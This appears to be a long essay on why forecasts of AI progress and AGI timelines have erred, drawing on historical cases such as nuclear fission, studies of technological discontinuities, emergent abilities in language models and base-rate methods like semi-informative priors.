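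The fallacy can't explain forecasts that were too pessimistic, including one of Bar-Hillel's own. *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) uses the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a context where a child has just found his toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, but current language models do so easily.

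GPT-3 is also an awkward example for Mitchell, because larger models with the same basic design went on to write programs and learn the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-3 was therefore a step towards wider abilities, although nobody knows whether the same approach will lead to AGI. Early success with an approach is poor evidence that further progress will follow, but it may still follow. Likewise, a world model that lets a robot arm plan how to move a cup may or may not be a first step towards general intelligence.

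### What people find easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but can hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Like Brooks, he explained this by saying that perception and movement had been evolving for much longer. People don't notice how much work their brains do when they look at a room or walk through a crowd, so they think these things are simple. Mitchell cites Herbert Simon's remark that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognise one's mother.

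Someone who judges how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people is therefore likely to predict physical skills too early and intellectual ones too late. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 made both errors. Their date for laundry-folding robots was too early, and their date for the Putnam mathematics contest was about 25 years too late.

Moravec's paradox fits the record less well for language and recognition. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that had proved hardest for machines. She also criticised the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng for saying in 2016 that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. His prediction has held up fairly well for recognising speech and objects.

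Part of the paradox may arise because people notice tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines, or the reverse, and seldom mention tasks that are easy or hard for both. The amount of training data may be a better guide to which tasks machines learn first. Developers had trillions of words of text, but RoboJEPA's developers had only a few thousand hours of robot recordings with actions.

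### Judgement without feedback

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assess AGI predictions using psychologists' findings about when experts judge well. Experts do best when a problem repeats, divides into smaller parts and can be analysed objectively, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when people expect some errors. AGI prediction clearly meets only the last of these conditions.

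A weather forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day can check 365 forecasts a year. A researcher who makes her first 20-year forecast about AI at 30 can't check it until she is 50, and can perhaps check a second at 70. In the meantime, she can't use results to tell good methods from bad ones.

Lack of feedback should make forecasts scattered and sensitive to wording, but not push them in one direction. The dates in the surveys were indeed widely scattered, and they moved by decades when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. Lack of feedback should also make credentials a poor guide to accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues observe that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth organisers should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but he was closer to the truth.

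Forecasts should improve when questions are short-term and answers come quickly. Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were better than those made in 2021, though different people made them. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed many technology forecasts, argues that detailed knowledge and good data also help. He admires internal memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software. But he chose his successful forecasters from memory, and notes that Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who had equally good information, gave the iPhone "no chance" of a significant market share.

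### Money and reputation

A forecast with a bold date can attract money and attention. The New York Times based its extravagant report about the perceptron on a demonstration by the US Navy, although Rosenblatt was cautious about practical uses. Both the Navy and the newspaper had reason to want attention for the project. Mitchell describes a cycle that can follow, in which apparent breakthroughs bring predictions and funding, then progress stalls and the funding disappears.

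After a disappointment, the incentives can reverse. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. If incentives shape forecasts, researchers should make bold predictions in good times and keep quiet in bad ones. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. This fits the incentive explanation, but experts might also have gone quiet because they had learned from the failed predictions.

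Incentives might also explain the popularity of dates about 20 years away. A researcher who gives such a date can claim to be working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong during her career. But in Armstrong and Sotala's data, non-experts favoured such dates at least as much as experts did. Even allowing for the data's faulty classification of experts, this counts against the explanation, because most non-experts had no career in AI to protect.

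The leaders of AI companies give earlier dates for AGI than most researchers in surveys do. They may exaggerate to attract investors, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to start such companies, and company leaders see unreleased models. A clean test would compare what the same people say in public and in private.

Scepticism can also bring a reputation. Luu mentions the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this did not happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" and later published even more dire predictions. After a quick look at well-known pessimists, Luu thinks they have been no more accurate than optimists. LeCun now has a financial interest in doubting language models, but a wish to raise money for AMI Labs can't explain his failed claim about the moving table, which he made in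 2022, almost four years before he founded the company.

### AGI before one's own death

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala found that 12 of 55 predictions (22%) matched the law to within five years.

That is close to what chance would produce. If the predictions were spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it, a ten-year span would contain about nine of them. With only 55 predictions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 34%, and it should be wider because many of the forecasters influenced each other. The data therefore don't rule out a mild tendency, but they show that most forecasters did not follow the law.

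Armstrong and Sotala did not test the looser idea that people predict AGI will arrive sometime within their lifetime. This is hard to separate from the preference for dates about 20 years away, because anyone under 60 who expects to live to 80 and predicts AGI in 20 years is also predicting it within their lifetime. A better test would ask people of different ages at the same time. If the hope of being saved by AGI influences their predictions, older people should give earlier dates.

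Ray Kurzweil is a famous apparent example. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years people's remaining life expectancy would grow by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this to happen by 2029. The date had moved 18 years later in 15 years, so it was now 13 years away instead of ten.

### Underestimated growth and underestimated requirements

People are bad at extending exponential growth, as William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in experiments published in 1975. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, from one hour to eight hours in a year. Someone who expects another seven hours of growth the following year will predict 15 hours, but if the doubling continues at the same rate, the length will reach 64 hours.

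If forecasters neglect exponential growth, their predictions should be too late, and the error should grow with time. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue for 2025 were too low in this way, as were many benchmark forecasts. But the more optimistic revenue forecasters and Cotra all expected exponential growth and underestimated its rate, so "neglect" is not quite the right word.

Other forecasters extended exponential trends too far. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual rise was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and was not accelerating. Patrick Dixon, another futurist, was roughly right that telephone lines would become cheap, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

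Forecasters also have to estimate how much computing power a task needs. If *C* is the amount available now, *R* the amount required and *T* the time it takes to double, the task becomes possible after

*T* × log₂(*R*/*C*).

If *R* is 1,000 times *C* and *T* is two years, the wait is about 20 years. A forecaster who thinks the task needs only 32 times *C* will predict ten years, which is too early, while one who knows the requirement but thinks doubling takes four years will predict 40, which is too late.

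Chess shows the effect of misjudging the requirement. IBM's figures for 1962 and 1997 imply that the speed of chess programs doubled about every two years. At that rate, speed would have risen only 32-fold in the ten years Simon and Newell allowed, but they were counting on heuristics, not speed.

A general bias towards optimism can't explain all these errors, because it would make every forecast too early, and some were too late. Adding ten years to every date in the 2016 survey would make the laundry forecast more accurate, but it would make the Putnam forecast wrong by 35 years instead of 25. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament were also too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and too cautious about AI at the mathematics olympiad. An adequate explanation has to account for which tasks and quantities people misjudge.

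### Targets that move

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess seemed to require intelligence until Deep Blue won by searching millions of positions per second. Companies can instead make a target easier to meet, and Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify.

The names of programs and tests can have the same effect. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell applies McDermott's warning to benchmarks. When a program outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, the press announced in headlines that computers were getting better than humans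 at reading, although the program might have relied on statistical shortcuts in the questions.

If vague or shifting targets explain the errors, people should argue about whether predictions came true, and argue less when the target is precise. The record fits this explanation. People still argue about whether deep learning hit a wall, as Marcus claimed, and about whether AGI already exists, but nobody disputes that AI reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. Shifting targets can't explain why Simon was wrong about 1980, though, because machines then could not do all human work under any interpretation of his prediction.

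The verdict on Bar-Hillel's forecast has changed over time without any change in its wording. Bar-Hillel (1959) advised researchers to settle for machines that assisted human translators, or for low-quality automatic translation. This was good advice for several decades, and Macklovitch (1995) largely agreed with him in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. Today his claim about the playpen is plainly wrong. His doubts about literature are harder to grade, because what counts as "an acceptable translation of a real work of literature" (Time, *Translation Trouble*) depends on who is judging.

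### Two verdicts on the futurists

Grading rules also underlie a dispute over how well people have predicted technology in general. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022) defended long-range forecasting against the charge that it is hopeless. Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He asked the company Arb Research to grade predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Nearly all were for at least 30 years ahead.

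Arb judged 23 of Asimov's predictions right, 29 wrong and 14 ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky left out the 14 and got 44%, which he found impressive for such detailed predictions. The figure is 35% if the 14 count as wrong and 56% if they count as right. On the predictions that Arb rated difficult, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases and Heinlein in 1 of 17.

Luu was much harsher that September. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their predictions as written. Kurzweil's supporters credited him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were only a year or two off. Luu accepted 4 of the 59 he could grade, or 7%. But strict grading also lowers the scores of good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% as written, but would have scored 78% to 89% with credit for getting the direction right.

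Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about how to use volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The volunteers rated 105 predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). A reply to Luu on the forum LessWrong, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, counts how many were "true" under different rules:

- 3 if the average rating must be below 1.5;
- 6 if the middle rating must be 1;
- 8 if the average must be below 2;
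- 14 if 1 must be the most common rating.

Suppose seven of ten people rate a prediction 1 and three rate it 5. The median and the most common rating are both 1, but the average is 2.2, so the prediction counts as true under two of the rules and not under the other two. Ratings of Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants were split in a similar way. The most common rating was 1, but many people chose 4 or 5, probably because people interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently.

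People can agree on a hit rate and still judge the forecasts differently. Judges found about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser read the book as claiming 90–95% confidence and called it grossly overconfident, while Karnofsky thinks 45% is respectable for interesting predictions. They can both be right, because a forecast's score depends on the confidence attached to it. If Kahn and Wiener had given every forecast a 95% probability, their average Brier score would have been about 0.50, compared with about 0.25 (lower is better) if they had given each one 45%.

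Karnofsky's evidence shows that some forecasters can say useful things about technology 30 years ahead. It doesn't show that forecasts of AGI deserve the same 40–50%, because Asimov and Heinlein did so differently on hard questions and nobody knows whom today's forecasters resemble. Luu's strict reading is better for people who have to act by a certain date. But his method is biased, because he refused to grade predictions that something "may" happen and then criticised futurists for being too certain.

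### Practices that improve forecasts

Good forecasting questions have rules precise enough for a stranger to decide the outcome. Christiano's definition of the hardest olympiad problem, for example, settled in advance what would count in unusual cases. Precise rules let people score a forecast and learn from the result. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance across many questions, because a good result on one or two may be luck.

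Stating probabilities makes that learning more exact. In a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the untrained forecasters' scores. Luu warns that adding a probability at the end of a weak analysis doesn't improve it. Forecasters have to use probabilities while weighing the evidence.

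Combining forecasts helps because, when forecasters disagree, their average forecast scores better than they do on average. Suppose Anna gives an event 60% and Ben gives it 90%, for an average of 75%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01 (lower is better), or 0.085 on average, while the combined forecast scores 0.0625. If it doesn't, they average 0.585 and the combined forecast scores 0.5625. The combined score is 0.0225 lower in both cases, and the gap is larger when people disagree more. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, which is why the large Hypermind crowd still missed the jump in MATH scores.

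Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. Diligence may explain both the frequent revisions and the accuracy, but new information clearly matters. For example, METR's result for Mythos Preview came out while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey was still open, which gave anyone who had already answered good reason to answer again.

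Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. AGI forecasters can at least use these methods on intermediate questions, such as when a robot will clear an unfamiliar table, and revise their AGI dates as those questions resolve.

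## Why discoveries are hard to anticipate

Forecasters can answer only the questions that someone thinks to ask, so they can't predict an idea that nobody has had. In 1930 a physicist could have guessed when people would first draw power from the atomic nucleus, but not when a chemist would find barium in uranium bombarded with neutrons, because nobody had a reason to look for it. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that this limit is logical, not just a lack of imagination.

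### Popper's argument and the wheel

Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the view that history follows laws from which one can predict its course. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
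2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Popper's main target was Marxism, but Mises Wire points out that the argument is meant to refute anyone who claims to predict the course of history. That would include people who say when AI will transform history.

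The argument depends on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because anyone who could say today what they will first learn tomorrow would already know it. By the same reasoning, he argued that a calculating machine could not predict its own future results without first doing the calculation, which would produce the result instead of a prediction.

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre illustrates the point with two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the first describes a rim, spokes and a hub. By describing the wheel, the first speaker has already invented it, so the prediction can no longer come true.

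Popper's argument works against predictions that describe a new idea in detail, but people can also predict a discovery by describing what it will do. The Stone Age forecaster could have said, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move a boulder within ten years. Definitions of AGI likewise describe what a machine will be able to do and leave open how it will work, so the argument does not rule out a prediction such as "AGI by 2040".

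Having an idea is also different from knowing that it works. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described several undiscovered elements, including their approximate weights and densities, and a chemist found one of them, gallium, four years later. LeCun has likewise described his architecture in detail without knowing whether it will produce general intelligence. He and his critics can disagree about its chances, but anyone who predicted its successor in equal detail would have to invent it.

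Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible. His third step applies only to the parts of history that depend on what future discoveries contain, and some effects depend very little on those details. For example, a machine that does office work for a tenth of the present cost would put pressure on office wages whether it used a JEPA or a language model.

### Nuclear energy before and after fission

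Physicists knew about the energy in atoms decades before they knew how to release it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace the discussion over the following decades in *Nuclear Fission*. Soddy later estimated that a pound of matter could equal 150 tons of dynamite. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected this to happen only after people had travelled to the Moon. They were right that the energy could be released and that the effects would be enormous, but they had no workable method and little idea of the date, and Haldane got the order of events wrong.

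In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them with an accelerator. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

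Newspapers nevertheless promised limitless power. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that such hopes were "moonshine". According to Badash and colleagues, he was speaking of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London Times report, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, leaves out this qualification. So does *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short item in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, which reports Rutherford as saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. His qualified statement was correct, but the version these newspapers printed was a forecast that failed in less than ten years.

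Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. Around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that research on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's security. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, suggests that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. A public lecture Rutherford gave in January 1936 is some evidence against this, because he said there that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if somebody could find a way to produce them with little energy.

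The moonshine remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London. While walking, he realised that neutrons could keep a reaction going if some element released two of them each time it absorbed one. Each new neutron could set off another reaction, so the number of reactions would double at every step. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard later dated the idea to September 1933, though historians dispute the timing.

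Szilard could say what the element had to do, but not which element would do it or whether any would. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His favoured elements, beryllium and later indium, were the wrong ones, and much of the patent depended on heavier versions of the neutron that nobody had observed. Szilard was not quite alone, since the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that a neutron reaction which produced more neutrons would solve the problem of releasing nuclear energy. But Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected theorist of the atom, said in 1936 that this goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

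By then physicists had split uranium without noticing. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons in 1934 and thought they had probably made elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that the substance they had taken for radium was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the neutron had made the nucleus stretch and split in two, and that each split released about 200 million electronvolts. When Frisch told him, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it before.

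Late that December, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent, because indium had failed. A month later he sent a cable telling it to ignore the letter. When he wrote the letter, he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, probably more than anyone else had, and he still had no sign that the discovery he needed was about to turn up.

Even after the discovery of fission, good physicists disagreed about what it meant. Frisch thought at first that a chain reaction must be impossible, because otherwise no natural uranium deposits would be left. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission could not happen, then saw the measurements and was soon talking about bombs. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote,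 Fermi said 10%. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured between 2 and 3.5 new neutrons per fission, enough for a chain reaction. Fermi's reactor produced the first sustained chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

Until fission was discovered in the winter of 1938–39, physicists could not have asked how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. By February 1939, this was the obvious thing to measure. Forecasts of atomic power made before and after that winter differ more in the questions forecasters could ask than in the forecasters' judgement.

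### How often technology jumps ahead

Finding out how common sudden advances are requires looking beyond the examples people remember. People remember nuclear energy because the sceptics turned out to be wrong, but few remember the American chemist Henry Bolton, who asked in 1900 whether discs of radium would light bicycle lamps.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), expanded until 2020, is the largest attempt to measure sudden jumps in technological progress with AI in mind. The researchers gathered examples of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, drawing on their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They found historical figures for 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, ships and superconductors, and measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by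 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and clearly off the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The last column leaves out jumps where the earlier trend was so short or irregular that the new figure could plausibly have continued it. Ten events caused the 14 jumps that remain. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives had gone from about half as strong as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as strong over a thousand years. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as strong, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of some 7,000 years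 of progress.

The study found such jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32%), but the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain one, and they regard the figure as a loose upper limit on the share of technologies that make such jumps. The results also depend on the measure and the trend used for comparison. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but the study found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warships had been following.

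Some jumps were predictable. Aeroplane speeds had been rising much more quickly than ship speeds, but aeroplanes could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed for a crossing jumped about fourfold. A person who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this without knowing how to build one. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles, which had to fly extremely fast to get that far. The economic effects of AI could jump in a similar way. A system that does nine of the ten steps in a job may save an employer little until it can do the tenth.

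AI Impacts' older page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that a large jump is unlikely unless AGI differs from other technologies, and that the arguments for such a difference are unconvincing but not hopeless. It relied on about five confirmed jumps of more than ten years of progress. Grace later counted 15 events that produced clear jumps of that size, which led her to think such jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not common. The default estimate of the chance of a large jump around AGI should probably rise a little too.

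The study measures departures from a trend, but people can be surprised even when progress follows the trend. AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, yet Deep Blue's victory in the middle of that period surprised a grandmaster who knew the programs well. Penicillin was a great discovery, but it didn't cause a sudden departure from the trend in American deaths from syphilis.

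### Three surprises in AI

The image-recognition result of 2012 was both a surprise and a moderate jump. The winner of the yearly ImageNet contest mislabelled 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, mislabelled 16.4%. That was an improvement of 9.4 points, or almost four years of progress at the earlier rate, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* counts it as three years early. It would be six years early on the assumption that the inverse of the error rate rises steadily, which is more realistic because errors get harder to remove as they become rarer. Both figures are based on only two earlier contests.

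Some people had expected a success of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three designers, was convinced beforehand that a large enough network would do well on ImageNet. In 2011 a Swiss group from Schmidhuber's laboratory had used graphics processors, as AlexNet later did, to train a network that recognised traffic signs better than people did. Fei-Fei Li had started ImageNet because she believed that computer vision needed far more data, though not with neural networks particularly in mind. AlexNet's success mainly surprised people who had stopped following neural networks during the field's long unpopularity.

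In May 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would often supply the French. Nobody had trained it specifically to learn this way, and its connections did not change as it learned. In OpenAI's test of two-digit addition, the full model got every answer right after seeing some examples, while a version less than a tenth of its size got only about half right.

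The principle was already known. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had trained a network that learned simple functions from examples in its input, without changing its connections. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had produced summaries when a user typed "TL;DR" after an article. OpenAI also expected larger models to be better at learning from examples, which was a main reason it tested this ability in GPT-3. But nobody seems to have published a dated forecast that ordinary text prediction would produce the ability. Many researchers were then designing special training methods for learning from few examples, which suggests that they did not expect it to arise without them.

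Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, were the most widely anticipated of the three. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to write out its reasoning at length before answering. On a hard American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, whereas the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had already trained a model on its own written explanations, using the ones that led to correct answers. Noam Brown, who had helped build the poker program Pluribus, said publicly when he joined OpenAI in July 2023 that a general version of the methods that let game programs compute for longer could bring huge gains.

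Brown and others foresaw the discovery's effects, but experts were less sure how to produce them. Many expected to need a second model to grade each reasoning step, or a search through possible steps as in AlphaGo. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success, but had got good results by rewarding a model mainly for correct final answers. During this training, the model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model began to write longer solutions and check its work.

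In all three cases the main ingredients already existed, and somebody had good reasons to think they would work. Nobody knew what would happen when someone combined them on a large scale, and the only way to find out was to try. The same is true of a hierarchical JEPA trained on video. However, a funder in 2011 or 2023 would have had to tell the people who were right from others who were just as confident about ideas that failed.

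### Predictable error and unpredictable skills

A language model's loss, or average prediction error, falls so smoothly as computation grows that developers can predict it very well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Particular skills are harder to predict from the loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed dozens of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

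A model's loss can fall smoothly even as it gains skills suddenly, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0 as it learns to add. Its average loss falls by only 0.00003, which is too little to notice on a curve that is at about 2.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way testers score the answers. If an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A tester who gives credit only for complete answers sees a long period of failure followed by a leap, while one who counts correct digits sees steady progress.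 In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which accepts only an exact match. Schaeffer's team also made skills seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This explains many jumps well, and it lets forecasters track partial credit and estimate when complete answers will follow. But people who use the system still see a jump, because a partly correct result is often useless to them. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and a robot that gets nine tenths of the way through putting a cup on a shelf may still drop it. Tracking partial credit also requires knowing which skill to measure. A forecaster in 2018 who was not thinking about learning from examples in a prompt would not have measured partial progress towards it.

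World models behave similarly. Meta's researchers could not have used RoboJEPA's smooth error curve to predict how much training the models would need before they could push an object.

### A forecast based only on the waiting time

Forecasters can estimate the chance of AGI without knowing how it will work, much as an insurer estimates the chance of a fire without knowing how it will start. One way is to extend a trend such as METR's. Tom Davidson used even less information in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He considered what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

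Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains that the method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, so every year without AGI is some evidence that the chance is low. The simplest way to do this calculation is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial after *n* failures. Applied to years, though, the rule absurdly implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten.

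Davidson replaced the 50% with a more sensible starting figure, which he based partly on how long people had taken to reach other ambitious goals in science and technology. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). (This keeps Laplace's assumption about how fast failures should lower the estimate, which Davidson also allowed to vary.) The chance of success within the next *m* years is then

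*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

About 70 years have passed without AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. If it was 1 in 100, the chance is 10/179, or about 5.6%. One can check whether a first-year chance is reasonable by calculating the chance it implied in 1956 that AGI would arrive within 50 years. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implied 14%, and 1 in 100 implied 34%.

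The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year of research today may be equivalent to many early years. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a certain amount of research or a certain increase in computing power. These definitions gave higher probabilities, and his central estimate in 2021 was about 8% by 2036.

Critics object that the method ignores nearly everything people know about AI. It would give the same answer today if the best program were still a chatbot from the 1960s. It also gives the failure to build AGI in 1960 as much weight as the failure in 2025, although the computers of 1960 could not have run AGI, so the earlier failure shows very little. A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* goes further and denies that it makes sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to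 give it a probability.

These are good reasons not to use 2.6% as a forecast, but Davidson intended it as a starting point to be combined with other evidence. If someone thinks we would be ten times as likely to see AI's present abilities if AGI were less than ten years away as if it were not, Bayes' rule raises 2.6% to about 21%, and 5.6% to about 37%. People will disagree about the factor of ten, but the calculation makes that disagreement explicit. Raising 2.6% to 90% would require evidence over 300 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not.

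### "A few breakthroughs away"

Researchers often say that AGI needs only a few more breakthroughs, as Hassabis did at Davos. The wait could still be long, depending on how long each breakthrough takes and whether researchers need one before they can start on the next.

The following example is the author's own illustration, and its figures are not estimates of the real waiting times. Suppose each breakthrough takes ten years on average and is equally likely to come in any year, however long people have already waited. Statisticians call this an exponential wait. One such breakthrough has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years. If AGI needs three that can come only in sequence, the chance that all of them arrive within ten years is

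1 − *e*⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 8%.

If different teams can pursue all three breakthroughs in parallel, the chance is 0.632³, or about 25%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the number of breakthroughs grows.

| Breakthroughs needed | All within ten years, in sequence | All within ten years, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 10% |

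Nobody knows the average wait for a breakthrough, and this uncertainty makes an early date more likely. If the average is equally likely to be 5 or 20 years, three breakthroughs in sequence have a 17% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 8% if it is known to be 10 years. The 5-year case raises the chance more than the 20-year case lowers it. The waits may also be linked, because a large increase in computing power or a very capable AI research assistant could speed up all three.

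The same arithmetic applies to Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, with perhaps one or two breakthroughs still needed. If he meant by the end of 2030, about five years after he spoke, and one breakthrough is enough, a 50% chance implies an average wait of about seven years for that breakthrough. If AGI needs two in sequence, it implies an average wait of about three years for each. The three AI advances described above came eight and four years apart, so seven years is consistent with recent history, while three would be unusually fast. This comparison is rough, because a longer list of important advances would have shorter gaps.

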